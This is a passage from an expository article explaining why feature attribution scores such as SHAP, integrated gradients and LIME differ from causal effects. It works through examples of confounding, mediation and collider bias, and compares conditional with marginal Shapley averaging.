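# Feature Attributions and Causal Effects: Why Attributions Need Interventional Tests, and How Mediation Analysis Supplies Them

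## What does a feature attribution measure, and what would make a claim about it causal?

A feature attribution is a score for how much one input of a machine-learning model contributed to the model's output. People use attributions to check that a model relies on sensible evidence, to explain a decision to the person it affects, and sometimes to learn about the subject of the data, such as a disease. Attribution methods do not in general compute causal effects, though in each of these uses people may be tempted to read the scores that way, for example by concluding that changing a feature that raised the risk would lower it. Causal inference, the study of what follows from interventions, has exact terms for stating what that reading would require. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that drawing causal conclusions requires assumptions beyond those needed to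 describe associations.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one model, which consisted of rules that people could read, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. An admission policy that followed the model would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

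Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; guessing gives 0.5). The team decided against using them on patients because the networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. Logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but a person could see that weight and correct it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a newer type of model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier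 and more aggressive care.

The asthma rule was fine as a prediction. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict outcomes under the care hospitals now give, but says it needs repair before anybody uses it to decide on treatment. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) draw a similar lesson from the case about models used in an environment unlike their training data. The belief that asthmatics would do much worse without hospital care came from medicine. The records alone could hardly have shown this, since most of the asthmatics in them had received the better care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalled taking the rule to the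 project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor and worked out the explanation.

### How attribution methods divide up a prediction

A predictive model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, such as a probability of death. A feature is one input variable, such as a patient's age or a word in a prompt. An attribution method returns a score $\phi_i$ for each feature. Most methods compare the input with a reference point, the baseline $x'$, and many make the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the additive pneumonia model, a doctor can read the scores off the risk curves. A neural network has no separate term for each feature, so a method must choose how to split the output among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded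 that no method does this without assumptions.

SHAP takes its way of splitting from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players who join a team one at a time. Let $N$ be the set of all features, $S$ a subset whose values we know, and $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ the output we would expect if we knew only those values. The score of feature $i$ is its Shapley value:

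$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when we learn feature $i$ after the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the score is the average change over all orderings. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores satisfy three requirements: they add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. None of these requirements is about causes. In practice the expectation is hard to compute, and the software often draws the unknown features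 from the data as if they were independent of the known ones.

Integrated gradients works with slopes. The plain gradient of a network, its rate of change at the input, can miss a feature entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Their remedy is to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

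$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example this yields 1, as it should. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline the user must pick, such as a black image. The original paper also argued that the method was in a sense the only right one. Later authors found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since proved uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

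LIME fits a small, readable model to the large one near a single input. To explain a classifier's label for a text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the text with random words removed and record the classifier's output for each. They then fit a linear model with only a few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and use its coefficients as the attribution. In one demonstration, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, an accident of the collection that would not carry over to other texts.

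These methods can disagree even on a trivial function. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of the output to $x_1$, while Shapley values with the same baseline assign one half to each feature. Both attributions sum to 1, and they concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. Resetting either feature alone to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each feature has an individual effect of 1. Neither method assigns 1 to both features, because each divides the total output between them according to its own rule.

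Attribution methods disagree substantially on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods can also agree with one another and still be wrong, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows. The paper scored features extracted from inside a neural network with a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few active features). In one arm of the experiment, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but their rankings matched poorly with the effects of intervening on the features. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one task, so it doesn't give a general rate of failure.

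### Effects on the model and effects in the world

"What is the effect of asthma?" can mean the effect of the asthma entry in a patient's record on a model's output, or the effect of the disease on whether the patient lives. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, mark this difference by using one symbol for the true feature of an object and another for the value given to the algorithm. The true feature and the input value normally coincide, but an experimenter can separate them by leaving the patient alone, changing the entry from "asthma" to "no asthma", and running the model again.

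In the additive pneumonia model, that experiment would raise the predicted risk. This is a causal effect on the model's prediction, not on the patient, and anyone with access to the model can measure it without knowing any medicine.

Zhao and Hastie give an example in which only one of the two effects exists. Hours of study determine a student's grade, apart from some noise, and a teacher fits a model that estimates the hours from the grade. Raising the grade in the model's input raises the estimated hours, but giving the student a few extra points in reality doesn't change how long they studied. The model is still a good tool for estimating hours, and an attribution that credits the grade with most of the output describes the model correctly.

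Zhao and Hastie also separate three senses in which people call a variable important: it has a large impact on the model's function, it improves prediction accuracy, or intervening on it would change the real outcome. Only the third sense is a claim about the world. Applied papers sometimes make this distinction too. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on predicting live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP score for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that modifying the variable would change the chance of a birth.

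### Causal graphs and interventions

To make causal claims about the world, we need a way to write down what causes what. A causal graph does this with arrows that run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. For the pneumonia patients, one arrow runs from asthma to intensive care, another from intensive care to death, and a third directly from asthma to death. Each variable has an equation that gives it as some function of the variables that point to it, plus noise. The graph usually comes from knowledge of the subject, because different graphs can fit the same data.

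An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets $X$ to the value $x$ from outside. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into $X$, so that $X$ no longer depends on its usual causes, and leaves the other arrows in place. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing a value and setting it with an espresso machine. When the gauge reads zero, the pressure in the boiler is probably low. If somebody breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure does not change. So $P(\text{pressure} \mid \text{reading} = 0)$ differs from $P(\text{pressure} \mid do(\text{reading} = 0))$, which equals $P(\text{pressure})$.

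Three arrangements of three variables account for much of the trouble with attributions.

A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, a fall-risk assessment ranked among the top SHAP predictors of heart attack. The researchers thought the model might be using the assessment as a proxy for old age and frailty. If so, old age is the confounder, because it leads to both the assessment and the heart attack. Using the assessment can make predictions more accurate when age and frailty are poorly recorded, but cancelling assessments would not prevent heart attacks.

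A collider is a variable with two causes, which become associated once we hold it fixed. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose $G$ then depends on carbohydrate intake $C$ and on diabetes $Y$ (1 if present, 0 if absent):

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have the disease. Take a glucose reading of 149. After an average breakfast, $C = 60$, the equation predicts 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so the patient almost certainly has the disease. After a very large breakfast, $C = 110$, it predicts 129 without and 169 with. The reading lies exactly halfway, and the probability of diabetes goes back to 15%. Among patients with the same glucose reading, then, more carbohydrate goes with less diabetes,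 although eating it protects nobody. The association arises purely from holding the collider fixed.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome, as intensive care is in the pneumonia case. The graph allows a possibility that is usually left out of accounts of the case, which is that asthma may have lowered the total risk of death in those hospitals because it got patients into intensive care. The doctors expected the direct effect of asthma, with patients given the same care as others, to be a higher risk. "Asthma lowers risk" could therefore be a true causal claim about the total effect and still be a disastrous guide to admissions, because the decision to admit changes the mediator.

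### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining what would have happened). In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to questions about the activations of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer.

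| Level | Question about the model | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | An observer can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes at this layer change refusal, under the conditions of the test |
| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied, would it have refused if the activations had been different? | The change would have produced a refusal on this prompt |

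Evidence from one level generally does not answer a question from a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost every system of causal mechanisms, even complete data at one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. More data of the same kind will therefore not help, but added assumptions can, and a causal graph is one way to state them.

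Researchers can get much further up the levels with networks than with patients. They can't go back and give a dead patient the other treatment, but they can fix a network's random choices, rerun the same prompt with a single activation changed, and see the answer. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, calling counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their caution matters most when the claim is about a human concept, such as honesty. Rerunning the network shows the effect of changing the activation, but not whether that activation represents honesty and nothing else.

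### Estimand, identification and module

A study must first define its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to measure. "The importance of asthma" is too vague. One estimand about the model is the change in $f$ when the asthma entry goes from 1 to 0 and the rest of the record stays the same. An estimand about the world, which may have a different sign, is the difference in death rates if hospitals treated all asthmatics with pneumonia as outpatients rather than admitting them all.

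Identification means showing that the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine the estimand. These assumptions are often drawn as a graph. If the graph shows that a study has measured the right variables to remove confounding (the back-door criterion gives the exact test), a formula expresses the effect of the intervention as averages over observational data. If the estimand is not identifiable, Kaddour and colleagues note, no amount of data will isolate the effect. The same problem arises inside a network. Joshi and colleagues consider a layer whose activations predict refusal accurately. An earlier layer might encode another concept that drives both those activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusal just as accurately even if the later layer had no effect on it.

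Researchers often study a group of features or internal components as one variable, called a module. A module might be all the entries on lung disease in a patient's record, or ten of a language model's attention heads (the parts that carry information between words). Intervening on a module means setting all its members at once. For attention heads, researchers commonly do this by activation patching, which replaces a component's value with the value it had in a run on another input.

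The effect of a module is generally not the sum of its members' effects. With $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, resetting either feature lowers the output by 1, and resetting both also lowers it by 1, because the first reset already brings the output to its baseline value. Integrated gradients gets this joint effect right because completeness forces its scores to add up to the difference in output between input and baseline. But completeness guarantees this only for the module that contains every feature. For a smaller module, such as the lung-disease entries alone, the sum of the scores can be far from the effect of intervening on it.

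## Why can an attribution differ from a feature's effect in the world?

A predictive model learns $E[Y \mid X = x]$, the outcome to expect after observing a feature's value, whereas the feature's effect in the world depends on $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$, the outcome to expect after setting that value. An attribution can differ from this effect even when the model is perfectly accurate and the attribution describes the model without error. Four causal structures can produce the difference: a hidden confounder, redundancy among measured features, a mediator that is assigned part of a cause's credit, and a collider.

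Checking attributions against true effects requires data with known causes. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict renewal from eight features, then compared the SHAP scores with the effects they had built in. The training data left out two variables that affect renewal: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer runs into.

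| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | none | positive |
| Discount | slightly positive | negative |
| Ad spending | none | positive |
| Sales calls | positive | positive, but too small |
| Regional economy | positive | about right |

Discounts, ad spending and reported bugs had the highest overall importance of the eight features, but a manager who acted on that ranking would have made a mistake with each of the three.

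### Hidden confounding

Salespeople in the simulation offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, so need influences both the discount and the renewal:

$$\text{discount} \leftarrow \text{product need} \rightarrow \text{renewal}, \qquad \text{discount} \rightarrow \text{renewal}$$

In these equations, a customer with a need score of −1 gets an average discount of about 31%, and a customer with a score of +1 gets about 19%. The lower need directly reduces the log-odds of renewal by about 2.5, while the larger discount adds back only about 0.04. Since the training data don't include need, a large discount mostly indicates a customer who is about to leave. The model is therefore correct to predict lower renewal for customers with large discounts, but giving the same customer a larger discount would make renewal slightly more likely.

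The attribution for reported bugs has the wrong sign for a similar reason. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, report a larger share of them, and renew more often. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and each bug a customer runs into lowers the log-odds of renewal by about 0.02. Dillon and colleagues imagine acting on this attribution by telling the chief of engineering to add bugs to keep customers. The error is easy to notice in this case because the advice is absurd.

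### Redundancy among measured features

The finding about advertising sounds perfectly sensible, and a company might discover the mistake only after spending the money. In the simulation, the company spends more on customers who use the product a lot and on those whose product recently had an upgrade. Usage and upgrades both raise renewal, and advertising does not:

$$\text{ad spending} \leftarrow \text{monthly usage} \rightarrow \text{renewal}, \qquad \text{ad spending} \leftarrow \text{recent upgrade} \rightarrow \text{renewal}$$

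Usage and upgrades are confounders, but unlike need they are among the model's inputs, so the model could have relied on them directly. It relied on ad spending because XGBoost favours simpler models, and using a single feature that sums up both causes makes the model simpler. The SHAP score correctly reflects this reliance. It differs from ad spending's effect in the world because several features carried the same information during training, and the task did not reward using the one that was a cause over the others.

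Another model might predict just as well and rank the features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for strongly correlated features that have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. If a model ranks one such feature above another, swapping the two features' roles produces a second model with the same error and the opposite ranking. Using a different version of SHAP does not help in this case. In experiments where the two effects differed slightly, two versions of SHAP still gave unstable rankings, and both became reliable only once the difference was large enough.

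The confounders of ad spending are in the data, so Dillon and colleagues could correct the estimate with double machine learning. This method predicts ad spending and renewal from the other features, then measures how the prediction errors for the two are related. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). When they applied the method to discounts, they estimated a large negative effect, because the data do not include need. An analyst could not have told from the estimates alone which one to believe.

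### Credit split between a cause and its mediator

Sales calls lose credit to a feature that they themselves influence. Calls lead to further interactions with the customer, and these help to secure the renewal:

$$\text{sales calls} \rightarrow \text{interactions} \rightarrow \text{renewal}, \qquad \text{sales calls} \rightarrow \text{renewal}$$

The simulation converts a score for each customer into a probability of renewal. An extra sales call adds 0.005 to that score directly, 0.015 through the interaction it brings, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. A model with both sales calls and interactions as inputs can compare customers who had the same number of interactions. Among them, an extra call no longer comes with an extra interaction, so that part of the call's effect is attributed to interactions instead. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on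 sales calls alone, its SHAP scores agreed better with the true effect.

The remedy is the opposite of the one for advertising, where the analysis had to include usage and upgrades. In both cases, two features carry overlapping information. Whether to keep the second feature depends on which one causes the other, and the overlap alone doesn't show that.

Attributions can miss a large mediated effect in real data too. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a classifier on US mortgage applications to predict which ones lenders would deny. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race. A causal analysis of the same data estimated that race accounted for 1.9 points directly and another 6.1 points through mediators, including credit score and debt-to-income ratio. The SHAP score was therefore about a tenth of the estimated total effect. The paper attributes the gap to SHAP crediting the indirect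 effect to the mediators. That explains the missing 6.1 points, but not why the score was also lower than the direct effect. The remaining difference may come from the way SHAP and the classifier share credit among correlated features. The causal estimates also rest on assumptions about confounding.

### Collider bias

When it is unclear whether to control for a feature, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control. They argue that leaving out a confounder makes nonexistent effects appear, while an unnecessary control tends to hide or split real ones. Colliders are an exception, because controlling for a collider can also make a nonexistent effect appear.

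In the diabetes example of Martin and Haufe, carbohydrates at breakfast $C$ and diabetes $Y$ both raise blood glucose $G$:

$$C \rightarrow G \leftarrow Y$$

The task is to predict diabetes, which 15% of patients have, from the other two variables. With two features, the Shapley value of breakfast is the average of two comparisons, one without the glucose reading and one with it:

$$\phi(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E[Y \mid C] - E[Y]\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E[Y \mid C, G] - E[Y \mid G]\bigr)$$

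The first bracket is zero, because knowing only the size of the breakfast doesn't change the probability of diabetes. For the second, consider again a patient with a reading of 149, whose probability of diabetes given the reading alone is 91%. If we also learn that the patient ate a very large breakfast, $C = 110$, the probability falls to 15%, because the breakfast is another possible explanation for the high glucose. The second bracket is therefore −0.76 and the Shapley value is −0.38. Across the simulated patients, large breakfasts are associated with negative scores, so a reader of the plot could conclude that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

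Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the feature under study differently from the other features, which they call its context. They observe the feature, but set the context by intervention. The importance of feature $X_j$ in the context $S$ becomes

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and the cc-Shapley value (for "causal context") averages this over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights, where $F$ is the set of all $n$ features:

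$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{X_j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; I_{do(S)}(X_j)$$

Setting the glucose value deletes both arrows into $G$. A reading that somebody has set carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so there is nothing left for a large breakfast to explain. The probability of diabetes is then 15% whatever the patient ate, and breakfast scores zero. The score of glucose does not change. No arrow runs into $C$, so setting the breakfast and observing it lead to the same probabilities. For two patients with a reading of 149, the glucose equation given earlier implies:

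| | Average breakfast ($C = 60$) | Very large breakfast ($C = 110$) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 99.8% | 15% |
| Glucose, both methods | +0.80 | +0.38 |
| Breakfast, Shapley | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Breakfast, cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 |

After the correction, the method is no longer complete, meaning its values don't always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In the right-hand column, the ordinary Shapley values add up to zero, as they should for a patient whose predicted risk is exactly average, but the cc-Shapley values add up to 0.38.

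A cc-Shapley value does not measure a feature's effect either. Glucose gets a high score, but it is a consequence of diabetes, so lowering the reading would not cure anyone. Martin and Haufe keep this association on purpose. They compare their method with do-Shapley values, which also intervene on the feature under study. Glucose and breakfast both get a do-Shapley value of zero, since neither causes diabetes in the example. Because cc-Shapley values do not intervene on the feature under study, they would not correct the score of reported bugs, whose association with renewal comes from a hidden confounder.

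To compute the values, Martin and Haufe need the causal graph and must assume that the variables' noise terms are independent. They can then fit each variable to its direct causes to estimate its equation, and simulate the interventions. Algorithms can recover the graph from data in special cases, such as linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise, but finding it generally takes expert knowledge. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With eight features, each one has 128 possible contexts, and every context requires two fitted models.

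Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a genuine cause. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both the index and the disease raise blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective because they compare patients with the same blood sugar, and cc-Shapley values restored the positive sign. Martin and Haufe also tested both methods on real measurements of proteins in cells, using a causal graph from earlier research. The ordinary values for one protein were mixed or negative, although its simple association with the target was slightly positive. The cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. The true score is unknown for these data, so the result is stronger evidence that the choice of method matters on real data than it is evidence for either method.

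Breakfast in the first example is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves a prediction without being associated with the target. A model can use it to subtract the meal's effect from the glucose reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, which makes age look important.

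A simple example has two features, with $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$ independent of the target $Y$. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly. It gives both features a weight of 1, yet its output is independent of $X_2$, because adding $X_2$ only cancels the $-X_2$ term in $X_1$. If $X_2$ were a protected attribute such as sex, a large weight on it could keep sex from influencing the output. Deleting $X_2$ makes the predictions worse, so $X_2$ would also appear important in a test that measures accuracy after removing features.

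Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is associated with the target. They list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature's values) among the methods that violate it. For Shapley values, however, the result can depend on how one defines a missing feature. Scoring every feature separately would satisfy the requirement but miss information that features provide only in combination.

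A reader cannot tell from the scores which of these structures is present. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) draws two graphs that differ in a single arrow. $X_2$ is a confounder in one, where it influences both $X_1$ and the target, and a suppressor in the other, where it influences only $X_1$. Attribution methods do not distinguish between them. A reader cannot infer the structure from a good fit either. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variance in simulated data. All five features received weights with absolute values between 0.32 and 0.34, although three of them did not cause the target.

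### When an attribution does match an effect

The regional economy's score matched its effect on renewal because the simulation draws the economy independently of everything else. No hidden variable influences both the economy and renewal, and no other feature carries the same information. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is rare in natural data, but an experiment can create it. If the company assigned discounts by lottery, discounts would no longer depend on need.

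Even when a feature is randomised, its attribution can differ from its effect because of the other features in the model. Sales calls in the simulation are as good as randomised, since no arrow runs into them, but SHAP still understated their effect because the model also included the interactions feature. Breakfast was independent of diabetes but still got a misleading score because the model also included glucose. To estimate a feature's total effect, an analyst therefore has to leave out the other features it influences.

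Analysts can check part of this from the data. Dillon and colleagues grouped the features by how much their information about renewal overlapped, and the economy overlapped little with any other feature. Discounts and reported bugs also looked fairly independent of the other measured features, but their scores had the wrong sign. Only someone who knew the business could have known that customers' need for the product affected both.

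Even in the favourable case, a single SHAP score does not measure a feature's effect. In a linear model with independent features, a feature with a positive effect gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data with linear relationships. The explanations often had the wrong sign, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. Dividing each SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average improved agreement with the true effects but did not make it complete. Dillon and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the scores against the feature's values and comparing the shape of the curve with the true effect.

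Molnar and colleagues give a condition for partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one feature varies. Such a plot shows the average causal effect if the model predicts well and the remaining features are the right ones to adjust for. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied the average change in a model's output when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. They proved that this change differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

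- the data contain every relevant variable;
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome;
- every independence in the data reflects the causal graph;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly.

The subscriber data violate the first condition, and the diabetes data violate the second. The theorem also covers only direct causes, so a feature that acts entirely through measured mediators would get an attribution of zero, however large its total effect is.

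### What attributions are still good for

One reply is that these methods exist to explain predictions, so it is unfair to fault them for not measuring effects in the world. Dillon and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who co-wrote the original SHAP paper, largely agree. A finance department forecasting revenue needs to know who will renew, and the positive score for reported bugs correctly describes how the model predicts that.

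In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that only the model matters when an applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model on real loans to predict default, then set up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the feature that had the highest score. The predicted risk fell much further with scores that credit only the features the model uses than with scores that spread credit over correlated features. A lower predicted risk does not show that these changes would make the applicant more likely to repay, and Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the real outcome.

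Attributions can also expose faults in data. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, some blood-pressure drugs had high scores in a model meant to predict future hypertension, probably because some patients already had hypertension but their records lacked the diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model. Its AUC on validation data fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922, because the removed cases had been easy to predict. The researchers needed no causal estimate to find this fault, but the scores were useful only because somebody knew why patients take these drugs. This fits Haufe and colleagues' objection that explaining the model alone is not enough even for quality control.

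The reply works better as a defence of the methods than of how people use them. Ragodos and colleagues found 150 business papers that applied SHAP or LIME, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. One paper claimed to have found what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Ragodos and colleagues accept using attributions to suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

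An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates that role. They took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking the genes by their Shapley values found more of the 40 than a random order did, and this time the scores that spread credit over correlated genes did better. A laboratory could use such a ranking to decide which genes to test first.

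## Does an attribution at least give the causal effect of an input on the model's output?

An attribution that measures no effect in the world could still measure an input's effect on the model's output. There is a good argument that one version of SHAP does this. The argument depends on how we fill in the features that are left out.

A Shapley value compares average outputs in which only the features in some set $S$ have their actual values. The remaining features, $\bar S$, need values too, because the model cannot run without them. Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the known values. Marginal averaging draws them from all cases:

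$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The conditional and marginal averages give the same scores when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation.

### The case for marginal averaging

According to Janzing and colleagues, the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They treat the inputs of the algorithm as causes of its output. Within the computer no input causes another, so changing the asthma entry in a record leaves the age entry as it was. An intervention that sets the inputs in $S$ therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, and the average output $\hat Y$ becomes

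$$E[\hat Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal average, so with marginal averaging, every bracket in the Shapley formula is the difference between the results of two interventions on the model. The only causal assumption needed is that the inputs cause the output, which is true by construction.

Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is a model that ignores one of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 half the time. For the input $(1, 1)$ the averages are:

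| Features with known values | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The score of $x_2$ averages the change from adding it first and the change from adding it second. Conditional averaging gives $\tfrac12(1 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$. This score is nonzero even though the model never uses $x_2$, because learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Marginal averaging gives 0.

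*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the same error for a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is $\rho$. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a weight of $\beta_2$, conditional averaging still gives the first a score of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it on correlated features.

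### Impossible inputs

Marginal averaging has its own drawback, because it can require running the model on inputs that never occur in the data. In the example above, we have to run the model on one such input, $(0, 1)$, to get the value 1/2 in the third row. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model whose features include age and possession of a driving licence. Marginal averaging combines one person's licence with another person's age, which produces some licensed drivers under 16. The model's output for such a person depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

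In the example, $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ agree on every input that occurs, so no one could tell them apart from the training data. Marginal averaging gives all the credit to $x_1$ for the first function and all of it to $x_2$ for the second. Conditional averaging gives each feature 1/4 in both cases, so it is useless for finding out which input the program reads. Marginal averaging does identify that input, but for someone studying the data, which input the model happens to use is only an accident of training.

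This is roughly what Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020, with marginal averaging to be "true to the model" and conditional averaging to be "true to the data". Later work has mostly kept that division, though not everyone accepts it. Rozenfeld regards impossible inputs as a practical problem that better data or models can partly remedy. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats them as a real drawback whenever the question is which features carry information about the prediction. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal scores can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. People who have a model's predictions but cannot run the model can use only the data-based kind of attribution. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for this case, though no such method could tell $f = x_1$ from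 $f = x_2$.

Readers of attributions may have preferences that neither theory predicts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several versions with professional analysts. The version they rated clearest draws each missing feature separately, ignoring even the missing features' dependence on one another, so it produces more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal averaging. This rating may help explain why marginal scores remain popular, though a clear explanation need not be accurate.

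Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument about the effect of inputs on the output, because the output on an unlikely input is still a fact about the program. However, a marginal Shapley value is not necessarily the effect of any particular change to the input.

### Why a score is not the effect of one change

Suppose a spam filter flags a message if it contains "prize" or "winner", and one word is enough. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 when the words are present, the filter computes

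$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$$

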